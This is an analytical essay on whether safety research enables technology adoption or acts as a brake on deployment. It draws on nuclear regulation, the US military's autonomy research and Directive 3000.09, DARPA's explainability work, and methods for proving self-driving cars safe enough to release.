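# Safety research as an aid to adoption or a brake on deployment

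## Two reasons to pay for safety research

Safety research studies how a technology can do harm and how to prevent, detect or limit that harm. Governments, companies and charities fund it for two reasons. Some argue that doubts about safety keep people from using a technology that would benefit them, and that research can remove those doubts. This is the enabler framing, which justifies safety research by the deployment or adoption it makes possible. Others argue that some systems should reach the public late, in restricted form or never, and that research can show which ones. This is the brake framing, which justifies safety research by its power to delay, restrict or stop a deployment.

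People have given both reasons for research on military machines that act without a human operator, on self-driving cars and on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Money and researchers are scarce, so funders have to choose which hazards to study. A funder who wants a product on sale soon may choose differently from one who wants to know whether it should go on sale at all. An agency's stated purpose is weak evidence of whether this happens in practice, since an agency can announce one aim and fund another.

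### The terms

A laboratory is doing safety research, for example, when it drops bicycle helmets onto a steel anvil from different heights and angles to learn which blows the foam fails to absorb. The tests produce knowledge about a hazard, and the helmet's maker may not welcome the findings.

Assurance means producing evidence that justifies confidence that a system is safe or reliable enough for a stated use. For example, a mechanic at a bicycle hire shop does assurance by measuring and recording each bicycle's stopping distance before it goes out. This gives the customer a reason to trust that bicycle on the road that day, though it teaches the mechanic nothing new about brakes in general.

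A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. British industry and its regulators came to rely on safety cases after a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. *AI safety cases*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, lists the usual parts as the setting, the hazards and their consequences, the controls, and the remaining risk. A parent arguing that a nine-year-old can cycle to school alone could give these parts as the route and time of day, the junction where lorries turn, the rule about getting off and walking there, and the chance that a driver will jump the light anyway. The evidence would be ten supervised rides on which the child followed the rule every time. The argument covers only that route in daylight, so it would not support letting the child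 cycle home from swimming in the dark in December.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe. The British Standards Institution's *safety case* (2023), a definition for automated vehicles, says "acceptably safe" instead. Tests alone can't show that a system is acceptably safe, because somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues separate two arguments that safety cases often run together, one that the system is safe and the other that the evidence deserves confidence. The ten supervised rides are evidence that the child is safe, but how much they prove depends on whether the child behaves as well with no parent riding behind.

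A release decision is a decision by a developer, a buyer or a regulator to put a system into use. The parent makes one on Monday morning by opening the gate. Neither the helmet laboratory nor the mechanic can make one, and much of the disagreement between the two framings is about who can.

### The two arguments

The enabler argument runs as follows.

1. A technology would do people a great deal of good if they used it.
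2. Doubts about its safety or reliability hold that use back. Buyers hesitate, regulators refuse a licence, or the public stays away.
3. Research can remove the doubts, either by repairing the faults behind them or by showing that the faults are rare.
4. So the research is worth as much as the benefits it brings forward.

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in emerging economies. They call safety and security "the conditions for sustainable innovation" and reject the view that safety work delays adoption. They argue that the Kenyan mobile payment service M-PESA spread because its security and institutional backing reassured users. They also cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, as a failure that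 came from ignoring local risks. These examples illustrate their argument more than they test it. They don't compare M-PESA with an equally secure service that failed, so the case can't show how much of its growth came from security. Bataan supports the argument that safety research slows deployment at least as well, since an early site study that stopped the project would have saved most of the money.

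The enabler argument still has considerable merit. Those who stand to gain from a release have money and a motive to spend it on safety research. The engineers who receive the findings want them, so there is a fair chance they will fix the faults that researchers discover. The weak point is the second premise. Doubt may hold a technology back because the doubt is correct, and if no fix exists, an honest study will strengthen that doubt.

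The brake argument needs one more step.

1. Some releases would do more harm than good, and the developer's own confidence is a poor guide to which.
2. Much of the harm would fall on people with no part in the release decision, or nobody could undo it afterwards.
3. Research before release can reveal the harm.
4. Someone who learns of it has both the power and the will to delay, restrict or stop the release.
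5. So the research is worth as much as the harm it prevents, even if the system never goes into use.

This argument is strongest where the harm is irreversible or falls on third parties. A company that would bear a tenth of the cost of an accident has reason to buy roughly a tenth of the protection that everyone together would want, and customers cannot correct this by shopping elsewhere if they are not the ones who get hurt. The argument depends most on its fourth premise here, because a frightening report prevents nothing if no one can act on it. Delay also harms people who are harder to identify, such as the patients, passengers or farmers who would have gained from a system that turned out to be harmless.

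Funding calls can sound alike under either framing, but three questions help distinguish them. The first is what the funder counts as success. For a funder who sees safety research as an aid to adoption, success is a system in use sooner or more widely, and a project that ends in advice against release is at best a disappointment. A funder who sees the research as a brake on deployment would consider the grant justified by that same advice, if it was correct.

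The effect of safety research also depends on who can act on a bad result. If only the team building the system sees the findings, it can fix the fault or continue without disclosing it. Sharing them with a regulator, or with a buyer who can refuse delivery, lets someone else stop a release that the team still wants.

Another question is whether a research programme studies hazards with no known fix. A funder who wants safety research to aid adoption has little reason to pay for measuring such a hazard, because the result would raise a new doubt about the system without resolving any. A funder who wants the research to act as a brake has a strong reason, since withholding the system prevents harm even when nobody can fix it. This is probably the most revealing of the three questions, because a reader can answer it from a list of funded projects without guessing at motives.

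### One project can serve both

A single study often falls under both framings, and nobody knows whether it will aid adoption or slow deployment until the results are in. If the helmet laboratory finds that a model protects well, the maker can print the result on the box and sell more helmets. If it finds that the foam splits in cold weather, a consumer agency can take the model off the shelves.

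People who want to reconcile the framings often say that cars go faster because they have brakes. The economist Joseph Schumpeter (1950) used the image in *Creative Destruction*, an extract from *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, to defend patents, trade secrets, long contracts and even some price-fixing against economists who saw only lost output in them. He argued that a firm investing in a fast-changing industry takes a risk it would refuse without some protection, so a restriction that looks harmful at one moment can raise output over decades. He wrote that there was no more paradox in this than in saying that motorcars travel "faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes".

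The comparison applies to safety research, with conditions. Brakes give a driver reason to go faster only if they can stop the car. Similarly, a test gives a buyer no reason to trust a system if dangerous systems pass it as easily as safe ones. Research can therefore justify adoption only if it could have produced evidence against adoption and someone was prepared to heed that evidence. Schumpeter also thought the net effect of restrictions depended on circumstances, and that a cartel system that covered everything might "sabotage all progress".

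### A worked example

This example is invented, and its units are arbitrary. A funder can afford one of two projects. Each month of earlier release is worth 10 units, so six months are worth 60. Project A has a 60% chance of bringing a release forward by six months and a 1% chance of stopping a release that would do 500 units of harm. Project B has a 5% chance of the earlier release and a 20% chance of stopping the harmful one. The expected values below multiply each chance by the value of the earlier release or the harm prevented, for harms of 500 and 100.

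| | Earlier release only | Harm avoided only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A, harm of 500 | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| Project B, harm of 500 | 3 | 100 | 103 |
| Project A, harm of 100 | 36 | 1 | 37 |
| Project B, harm of 100 | 3 | 20 | 23 |

A funder who counts only earlier release prefers A by 36 to 3, whatever the size of the harm. A funder who counts only harm avoided prefers B, by 100 to 5 if the harm is 500 and by 20 to 1 if it is 100. A funder who counts both prefers B if the harm is above about 174 and A if it is below. B leads by 103 to 41 at a harm of 500, and A leads by 37 to 23 at a harm of 100.

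So the choice of problem depends on who chooses. A manufacturer that profits from early release and doesn't pay for accidents will always fund A, which is a mistake for society when the harm is 500. A regulator that is blamed for accidents but not for delay will always fund B, which is a mistake when the harm is 100. Neither has to be dishonest or careless to make these mistakes, because each considers only the consequences it answers for. With a harm of 500, a manufacturer that expected to be liable for more than about 35% of it would choose B out of self-interest.

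The 20% in Project B also combines three separate chances: that the danger is real, that the project finds it, and that someone then stops the release. If the people in charge would go ahead with the release regardless, the 20% drops to zero and B is worth 3. Even a funder who counts everything should then prefer A. Weak control over release decisions can therefore discourage research into dangers long before anyone is considering a release.

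The example leaves out false alarms, which would count against B, and treats the size of the harm as known. In real disputes, that size is usually one of the things the research would have to establish, so two funders with the same values can still disagree about which project to back.

### Undone science

When one kind of chooser dominates, the result may be what sociologists call undone science, which is research that affected groups say is needed but that goes unfunded or ignored. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2009) develop the idea in *Undone Science* through four studies based mainly on interviews and observation, and they credit it to their co-author David Hess. In a later book, also titled *Undone Science*, Hess uses the idea to connect research on social movements with research on science and technology.

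The study closest to the two framings concerns chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes. North American regulators judged these chemicals one at a time, restricting a chemical once research had shown it to be harmful. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US–Canadian advisory body, wanted to treat the whole class as suspect and make industry justify its uses. Frickel and colleagues compared what each approach would study and what it would neglect. Under the regulators' approach, scientists identified the occasional unsafe chemical while industry kept developing new ones, and no one searched systematically for chlorine-free substitutes. Under the critics' approach, industry would have had to develop those substitutes. The critics also argued that testing every chemical was impossible because there were tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of substances and by-products.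 If they were right, each call for more research on a single chemical supported a system that could never test them all.

Outside pressure can prevent research as well as hold back products. In another of the four studies, based on interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious US universities, some avoided work on primates because they feared animal rights activists. Others avoided trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, because a strong abstinence movement had made the subject taboo.

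The concept of undone science has limits as evidence. Frickel and colleagues call their work exploratory and leave open how far it applies beyond the fields they examined, three of which concern health and the environment. Competent people may also disagree about whether a question that one group calls undone science is worth asking. To show that a topic is neglected, someone has to count what researchers study. Neglect also has causes other than the framing, such as tight budgets or bad management, as the history of reactor safety shows.

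### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety, according to the *History* page of its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). By the late 1960s the pressing question was whether emergency cooling would keep the fuel in large new reactors from melting after a pipe broke. Manufacturers thought further research was largely unnecessary. The AEC's licensing staff wanted a study of designs that could survive a melted core, but the division that controlled the money ignored them, according to the NRC's history *Containing the Atom*. Annual spending on water-reactor safety fell from over $30 million to about $23 million as the AEC gave priority to the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns. White House budget limits and a poor contractor also held the work back.

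In late 1970, researchers tested emergency cooling on a nine-inch model of a reactor core. About 90% of the cooling water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The model differed too much from a real reactor to show whether emergency cooling would work in one. But according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history, the Atomic Energy Commission was under pressure to license plants faster and kept the result even from its overseers in Congress. The public hearings that followed in 1972 and 1973 filled 22,000 pages.

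*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that President Ford signed the law dividing the agency in October 1974, and that separate bodies for regulation and development opened in January 1975. Critics had wanted the split to improve safety, while President Nixon had asked for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing, presumably to speed it up. Four years after the split, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes melted about half the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Regulators and industry had concentrated on large pipe breaks and had done little research on small failures like the stuck valve.

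## How the Pentagon came to treat distrust as the obstacle to autonomy, 2011–2020

The US Department of Defense, like the Atomic Energy Commission before it, had to both promote a technology and police it. In July 2012 its science advisers reported that the armed forces made too little use of autonomy, meaning a machine's ability to act by itself within limits people have set. In November the department required three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before anyone could develop or field them. The July advice shaped a research programme, and the November rule depended on one part of it, the search for ways to test machines that choose their own actions.

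### What the Defense Science Board asked for

The Defense Science Board is a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense. In March 2010 the under secretary in charge of acquisition asked it for a plan that would let the armed forces exploit the "battlefield potential of autonomous systems" quickly and at little cost. The under secretary also asked the board to look for weaknesses that an enemy could use and for barriers to wider use, such as "failures of imagination", but did not ask which systems the armed forces would be better off without.

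The Defense Science Board's task force on autonomy finished gathering information in October 2011. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), put misperceptions first. The task force wrote that the word "autonomy" made the press and some military leaders picture computers "taking uncontrolled action", and that this fear was limiting adoption in some cases. It thought this picture was wrong because people supervise every autonomous system at some level and designers set the limits of its software. It added that the armed forces neglected functions that already worked, such as automatic landing and automatic return to base after a lost radio link. *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems* (Goldsmith, 2012) repeated a journalist's summary that a "cloud of distrust and misunderstanding" hung over the Pentagon's robots.

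The same study contains better reasons for distrust than misperception, and operators who distrusted unmanned systems in 2011 may have been right. No unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before it reached the field, because commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan needed the machines at once. Troops often first learned to use them in combat. The task force complained of brittle designs and linked more autonomous platforms to new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire. Its covering letter listed poor design, uncoordinated research and rushed deployment as the key obstacles.

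The task force then wrote that, for commanders and operators in particular, the difficulties of complex software and poor design could "collectively be characterized as a lack of trust". This shifts the problem slightly, from a fault in the machine to a state of mind in its user, which training can change without fixing the fault. The Board recommended work on both, including training that would "explicitly build trust" and a research programme on testing.

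In a traditional test, engineers write down how the system should respond, run a script and compare the result with the specification. This method fails when a machine picks its own route to a goal, because nobody can list every situation it might meet or the right response to each. Safety staff at test ranges limited testing further by keeping unmanned machines to scripted paths and often aborting a test when one strayed, which in many cases destroyed or damaged the machine. The Board asked researchers for ways to choose test cases, for better simulation, and for test environments that included the people who would use the system. It also asked for interfaces that show why a machine made a decision, and for ways to measure how far users trust it.

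### What Directive 3000.09 asked for

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, instead set rules to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead a weapon to attack something its operators did not intend. Ashton Carter, who had held the acquisition post when the Board received its request, signed the directive as deputy secretary.

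Three groups of weapons could go through ordinary procurement:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected;
- weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attack under human supervision, provided that they don't select people as targets;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

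Any other weapon needed approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. For the first approval, they had to confirm that the design allowed "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that the weapon would break off or request instructions if it could not finish an attack in the time its commander intended, and that a test plan and a preliminary legal review existed. For the second, they needed test results from realistic conditions, including enemy interference, as well as trained operators and a full legal review.

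Researchers and testers now also had to look for unexpected behaviour that arises when a system operates in a complex environment, and to test again after every change. The under secretary for acquisition had to oversee research priorities for autonomy in weapons, including new test methods. The under secretary's office had also sponsored the Board's study and held one of the three approvals, so the same official was responsible for getting more autonomy into service and for refusing some of it. A separate director of operational testing had to judge whether the weapons under the director's oversight had passed enough realistic tests.

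Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls the directive the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive came out two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published their own report on such weapons, too soon to have been a response. Critics who wanted a ban were unimpressed. Gubrud's *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) reads the directive as presuming that the United States would develop and use these weapons, and quotes an instruction that commanders "shall" use them in accordance with the directive. That clause can equally be a condition on how commanders use any weapon they receive, but the larger point is right, since the directive contains no ban. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary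 from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the directive never required a human "in the loop" either, though it describes the senior review as "incredibly rigorous".

The directive was a real brake on deployment because named officials could stop a weapon before the department had spent much on it, and a bad test result gave them grounds. But when the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive every requirement of the senior review except the legal one. The military had already sent untested machines to Iraq and Afghanistan to meet urgent needs. The directive stayed in force until January 2023, when the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it.

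### Four areas of research

The Board's advice reached the laboratories through the Autonomy Community of Interest, a group of Pentagon scientists and managers who coordinated research across the services. Zacharias, the Air Force's chief scientist, wrote in *Autonomous Horizons* that the Community based its choice of four technical areas on the four emphases of the Board's 2012 research recommendation.

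| The Board's emphasis in 2012 | The Community's area | A problem it worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Perception in a complex battle space | Machine perception, reasoning and intelligence | Understanding a scene well enough to describe it to a soldier |
| Natural interfaces and trusted collaboration | Human–machine interaction and collaboration | Handing a task from machine to person without confusion |
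| Large-scale teaming | Scalable teams of autonomous systems | Keeping a team working after it loses members |
| Test and evaluation | Test, evaluation, validation and verification | Predicting and correcting bad behaviour while a system runs |

In *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, Bornstein (2015) put the department's science and technology funding for autonomy at $149 million in the fiscal year 2015 budget. The six reasons he gave for the spending were all reasons to use autonomous systems: savings in manpower, round-the-clock presence, harsh environments, new missions, medical care and logistics.

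The project list doesn't support the view that the research was salesmanship. In its programme on human trust, the Air Force studied complacency as well as suspicion. It also planned a field study of Auto GCAS, a system that takes over a fighter aircraft's controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Bornstein listed testing problems that nobody knew how to solve. One was the "state-space explosion", in which the possible combinations of situation and decision multiply until no test programme can cover them. Another was emergent behaviour, where parts that work separately do something unplanned together. An honest study of either problem could give an official a reason to refuse approval.

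Testing may still have had lower priority than the other three areas. Bornstein described a pilot initiative of seven projects, including a robot squad member and an unmanned wingman for fighter pilots, and placed all seven under those three areas. One small testing project studied whether the department could license an autonomous system the way it certifies a human operator, by checking its training and competence. He recorded no plans for further studies after it ended.

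### Calibrated trust

The Community's goal for people and machines was calibrated trust, or reliance that matches how reliable a system is in the conditions at hand. A pilot with calibrated trust lets the autopilot fly in clear weather and takes over when ice blocks a sensor it depends on. Calibrating trust is different from increasing it, because calibration sometimes requires the user to rely on a machine less.

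Zacharias presented the idea as three levels of trust: over-trust, under-trust and "just right". He gave accidents as examples of over-trust. In one, a DC-10 airliner touched down roughly halfway along a runway at Kennedy Airport, about 50 knots above the target speed. A faulty automatic throttle was probably responsible, but the crew, apparently not watching the airspeed, never noticed.

He also used arithmetic to show how much reliability depends on the way a person and a machine work together. Suppose the person makes the right decision 90% of the time and the machine 85% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If the pair fails only when both are wrong, its reliability is 1 − (0.10 × 0.15), or 98.5%. If the person works only with what the machine passes on, so that both must be right, its reliability is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%, worse than either alone.

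The pair can reach the 98.5% ceiling only if they settle on the right answer every time they disagree. An operator who always defers to the machine gets 85%, and one who always ignores it gets 90%. To do better than 90%, the operator must therefore know when to defer. Merely trusting the machine more moves the result towards 85%. The ceiling itself may be too high, because it assumes that the operator and the machine make errors independently, and fog or a decoy may fool both at once.

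So a programme that aims at calibrated trust should sometimes make people more suspicious, as Zacharias recognised. To improve trust, he proposed systems that can explain their reasoning, monitor their own health and train alongside their users, but he also warned against lifelike avatars and glib conversation, which lead people to credit a machine with abilities it lacks.

### Trust as the centre of the 2016 study

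In November 2014 the under secretary for acquisition asked the Defense Science Board to study autonomy again, this time to identify the problems in science, engineering and policy that stood in the way of greater use. The resulting *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) gave trust a more central place than before. It called trust "core to DoD's success in broader adoption of autonomy" and concluded that the department had to speed up that adoption.

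The team separated trust from trustworthiness more carefully than the 2012 task force had. Designers had to make a system reliable for its mission and let people in the field see whether it was still working within its competence. The barriers to trust followed from these two requirements. A machine may sense and reason so differently from its human partner that neither can predict the other. It may fail to detect that it has left the conditions it was built for. It may leave no record that explains its decision, or keep learning until the original tests no longer apply. The team warned that both over-trust and under-trust would lead people to misapply these systems.

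Its first recommendation concerned engineering practice. Developers should:

- build software in modules, so that they can replace one part without retesting the whole;
- decide early which functions belong to people and which to machines, while leaving room for the division to change;
- budget from the start for data, simulation and testing;
- bring in red teams, independent groups that attack a design as an enemy would, at every stage.

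Most of this would make a machine safer whatever its users felt about it. The team presented the recommendation as one of eight meant to build trust while speeding up adoption. The eight also covered cybersecurity, test methods, workforce training, technology scouting, governance and defence against other countries' autonomous systems. Because "trust" was used for all of these, readers can't tell from the word alone what a given project studied.

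The word did make a difference in how the team handled public objections. By then, prominent scientists had warned against autonomous weapons in an open letter. The team noted that official documents alone had not eased public concern, and it feared a backlash that would spread to non-lethal systems. It advised the department to make its policies clear. That advice makes sense if the public has misunderstood the policies, but it does not address the objections of people who understand them and still think the weapons are wrong.

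### Two DARPA programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, worked on both halves of the trust problem. Its Explainable AI programme addressed one half, what users understand. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it for four years from 2017 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

The programme was a response to the rise of machine learning. Machine learning systems find their own patterns in data, and even their builders often can't say why a system gave a particular answer. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argued that this opacity would limit how effective such systems could be, and the Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) gives the same reason. But Gunning's list of questions users want to ask a machine includes "When do you fail?" as well as "When can I trust you?", and a truthful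 answer to "When do you fail?" could lead users to keep a system switched off.

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha wrote that the program aimed to create systems that people can understand and "appropriately" trust. They divided the work into three parts: developing learning methods that produce more explainable models, designing interfaces that present explanations to users, and finding out what people need psychologically for an explanation to help them.

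The last part matters most for calibration, because an explanation can persuade people without informing them. In an invented case, software labels 100 vehicles in aerial images as trucks or missile launchers and gets 80 right. An analyst decides whether to accept each label, first without explanations and then with one of two displays.

| | Correct labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | All labels accepted |
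|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Display A, a confident sentence | 76 | 19 | 95 |
| Display B, the part of the image that decided the label | 72 | 4 | 76 |

If the funder measures trust by how often analysts accept the software's advice, display A wins easily. It even reduces the analyst's total mistakes from 30 to 23, because the analyst rejects fewer correct labels. But it nearly doubles the number of wrong labels the analyst accepts, and if one of those turns a farmer's truck into a target, rejecting fewer correct labels doesn't make up for it. Display B cuts total mistakes to 12 and wrong acceptances to 4. Researchers can distinguish the displays only if they include cases where the software is wrong and count them separately.

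Assured Autonomy, the other DARPA programme, worked on the machines themselves, specifically vehicles and aircraft that rely on machine learning for some of their control. A conventional safety case describes the system as tested, so it goes out of date if the system learns or meets conditions outside the tests. The programme aimed for continual assurance, in which engineers collect evidence during design, monitors check whether the running system is still in conditions that the evidence covers, and the safety argument changes as new results arrive. Bornstein's 2015 goals for testing had already included run-time monitoring, recovery from bad decisions and reusable assurance arguments.

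This approach gives an operator a better reason to trust the machine than an explanation does, because a monitor can stop the machine or hand over control when nobody is watching. A monitor can compare the machine's surroundings with those in the test records, but it can't determine whether the task was a good one to give a machine.

### The questions left to others

The portfolio favoured questions about one system and the side using it: whether the machine sees correctly, whether its operator understands it, whether the team works well together, and whether the tests are informative. Critics of military autonomy also ask what happens when rival forces both rely on fast machines, because one side's system may mistake the other's defensive move for an attack and respond before any person can intervene. They question whether some weapons should exist even if they work perfectly.

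Bornstein ended with seven enduring gaps in autonomy research: software architecture, planning, teams, learning, communication, shared understanding and the assessment of systems that learn. The list omits escalation between rivals and the question of whether to build a weapon at all. The Board did consider adversaries in 2012, when it found little evidence of planning against enemy autonomous systems. It recommended including those systems in war games and studying how enemies might respond to American ones, but the purpose was to avoid surprise. In 2016 the Board praised autonomy for letting the United States act faster than an opponent, which is the condition that worries people who study escalation.

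The 2016 team came close to the question once, when it said that one issue it had grappled with was whether autonomous systems, by saving lives, might leave the country "less deterred from pursuit of foreign policy objectives". In its summary, the team recommended no research on this issue.

These omissions are limited evidence, because the Community of Interest coordinated laboratories, and an engineering group would not normally fund work on deterrence or ethics. Other parts of the Pentagon may have paid for such studies. The directive also gave senior officials, advised by lawyers, the decision whether to build a particular weapon. But the lists show that the programme built on the Board's advice gave those officials much more help in judging whether a weapon would work as intended than whether it was desirable.

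### The case for working on trust

Defenders of the programme make a strong argument that a system cannot protect people who don't trust it enough to use it. A robot that finds roadside bombs keeps soldiers away from them only if the soldiers send it. A collision-avoidance system does not protect a fighter pilot who has switched it off because it once intervened needlessly. The 2016 Board argued that without justified trust the department would use autonomous systems only for missions it could not carry out any other way. It added that opponents could buy much of the same technology, so holding back would not keep autonomy off the battlefield.

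This argument is convincing for protective systems that already work, and it explains why so much of the research dealt with interfaces and training. It supports the 2012 diagnosis less well, because the Board had found that machines were reaching the field without completing their tests. In those cases the distrust was useful information, and the right response was to test the machine before reassuring the operator.

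The reply also depends on who needs protecting. A ship's crew that distrusts its own missile defences bears most of the risk itself, but when a weapon searches for targets on land, some of the risk falls on civilians who have no part in operating it. Those civilians gain a great deal if the operator knows when to stop trusting the weapon, and nothing from the operator trusting it more.

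## Proving a self-driving car safe enough to release, 2015–2020

The armed forces could send an untested machine to a war zone if a commander needed it urgently, but a company that wants to sell driverless cars to the public must first convince a licensing authority or its own lawyers that the cars are safe enough. Around 2015 engineers began to say openly that they had no workable way to do this. Over the next five years carmakers, governments and universities did a great deal of safety research to find one, usually arguing that proof would get the cars onto the road.

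### The approval trap

Winner, Graupner and Wachenfeld (2015), in *How to Address the Approval Trap for Autonomous Vehicles*, examined the step between building a self-driving car and selling it, when someone has to confirm that the car is no more dangerous than a human driver. A company falls into the approval trap when it has built a self-driving car, perhaps a very good one, but can't show that it is safe enough to sell.

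The trap exists because human drivers rarely kill anyone. According to German figures for 2013, an average driver covers about 770,000 km in a lifetime and causes 1.4 reported accidents, but only about one driver in 450 ever causes a fatal one. Testers would therefore have to drive a self-driving car for hundreds of driving lifetimes to observe how often it kills people.

An ordinary car doesn't need to be proven safe in this way, because its approval covers the machine and leaves the judgement to a licensed driver. Makers of driver-assistance systems tested them over 1 million to 10 million km, but a driver remained responsible there too. The old tests therefore don't cover the decisions that a self-driving car takes over from the driver.

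Winner and colleagues concluded that approval was "not imaginable" with existing methods. They wrote that the industry could either abandon development or "disarm the trap", and they attempted the second. They listed what testers did not know, including which test cases represent the worst situations a car will meet, how to recognise a critical situation in the data, how surroundings affect the sensors, and whether a simulation is realistic enough to count as evidence. One proposal was to run self-driving software in cars that people drive, without letting it control the car, and record what it would have done.

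### How many miles would prove it

Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, calculated the size of the problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Suppose a car causes R deaths per mile. The chance that it drives one mile without a death is 1 − R. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − R)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Rn) when R is tiny. Testers who have seen no deaths in n miles can rule out a rate of R or higher with confidence C if a car that bad would get through the test only 1 − C of the time:

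e^(−Rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / R

In 2013, US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher (−ln(0.05), about 3.0, divided by the 2013 rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

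That distance is the best case, because a single death during the test would raise it to about 435 million miles by the same reasoning. The test would still show only that the car is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure the car's own death rate and to show that it was safer than human drivers, and did the same for injuries and crashes.

| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
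|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. A larger fleet could drive enough miles within a few years to measure crash and injury rates, so the difficulty of proving safety before release mainly concerns deaths. But a good record on minor crashes doesn't guarantee a good record on deaths, because a car may handle ordinary traffic well and fail badly in a rare situation.

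Proving a car safer than human drivers also takes more miles when the improvement is small. If the true improvement is 5%, the last calculation requires 215 billion miles. Engineers would change the software many times over that distance, and nobody could be sure that the early miles still reflected the current version's safety.

One objection is that the calculation treats the car as a complete unknown. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, calls this unrealistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it is driven. Test miles then add to that confidence. Suppose, to take an invented example, that engineers have good grounds to think a car is 90% likely to be ten times safer than a human driver and 10% likely to be five times more dangerous. After 27.5 million miles without a death,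 a tenth of the RAND distance, the chance that the car is the more dangerous kind falls from 10% to about 2.5%.

The example depends on the engineer having "good grounds" for starting at 90%, since one who starts there out of optimism will finish too confident. Researchers therefore needed evidence other than mileage. Kalra and Paddock called for simulation, mathematical models, scenario tests and pilot studies, and warned that even these might not establish safety before public use.

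### Scenario testing in Germany

The German government and car industry took up the problem in January 2016 with a joint project called PEGASUS. It ran until June 2019 and cost €34.5 million, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy paid €16.3 million. The 17 partners included Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, the testing company TÜV SÜD and two scientific institutes.

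BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and a partner in PEGASUS, describes the project's aim as a test procedure that would "enable the rapid introduction of automated driving in practice". DLR, the German aerospace centre that coordinated the project, expected it to have a key role in "paving the way to the market introduction" of automated cars. In *PEGASUS Method for Assessment of Highly Automated Driving Function*, Form gave Volkswagen's view that the basic technology already worked but that existing release tests were insufficient, too expensive and too complex.

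The partners chose a modest test case, a "highway chauffeur" that drives on motorways at up to 130 km/h and can ask the human to take over. They left out construction sites, motorway entrances and exits, and extreme weather. As Steininger (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, explained for TÜV SÜD, German motorways had one fatal accident per 614 million km, and showing that the system halved this risk would take 6.14 billion km of driving. PEGASUS replaced most of that distance with chosen situations, in these steps:

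1. Engineers collect requirements from laws, standards and ethical guidelines. A German government ethics commission had said that automated driving was reasonable if it promised less harm than human driving overall.
2. They gather recordings from test drives, accident records, driving simulators and studies of everyday driving, and convert them to a common format.
3. They describe a situation in words, such as a car approaching a slow traffic jam on a three-lane curve in summer rain. This is a functional scenario.
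4. They turn it into a logical scenario by giving each feature a range. The car's speed may be 80 to 130 km/h, the jam's speed 0 to 30 km/h and the rainfall 0.1 to 10 mm an hour.
5. They pick one value from each range to get a concrete scenario that a computer or a driver can run, for example 100 km/h towards a jam moving at 30 km/h in 2 mm of rain.
6. Software runs many concrete scenarios in simulation, looking for crashes and for the boundary between safe and unsafe values. Testers repeat selected cases on a proving ground, with robot cars and soft targets, and then drive on real roads to look for surprises, which go back into the database.
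7. Assessors mark each run as a pass or a fail and use the results in a safety argument.

The traffic-jam scenario has ten features with ranges. Testing ten values for each would require ten billion concrete scenarios, so the software has to search for dangerous ones instead of trying them all. Even a thorough search reveals little about risk without data on exposure, meaning how often each situation occurs on real roads. A car that fails in one scenario in a thousand may be safe if that scenario is very rare, but deadly if it is common. Steininger acknowledged that better knowledge of exposure would strengthen the argument.

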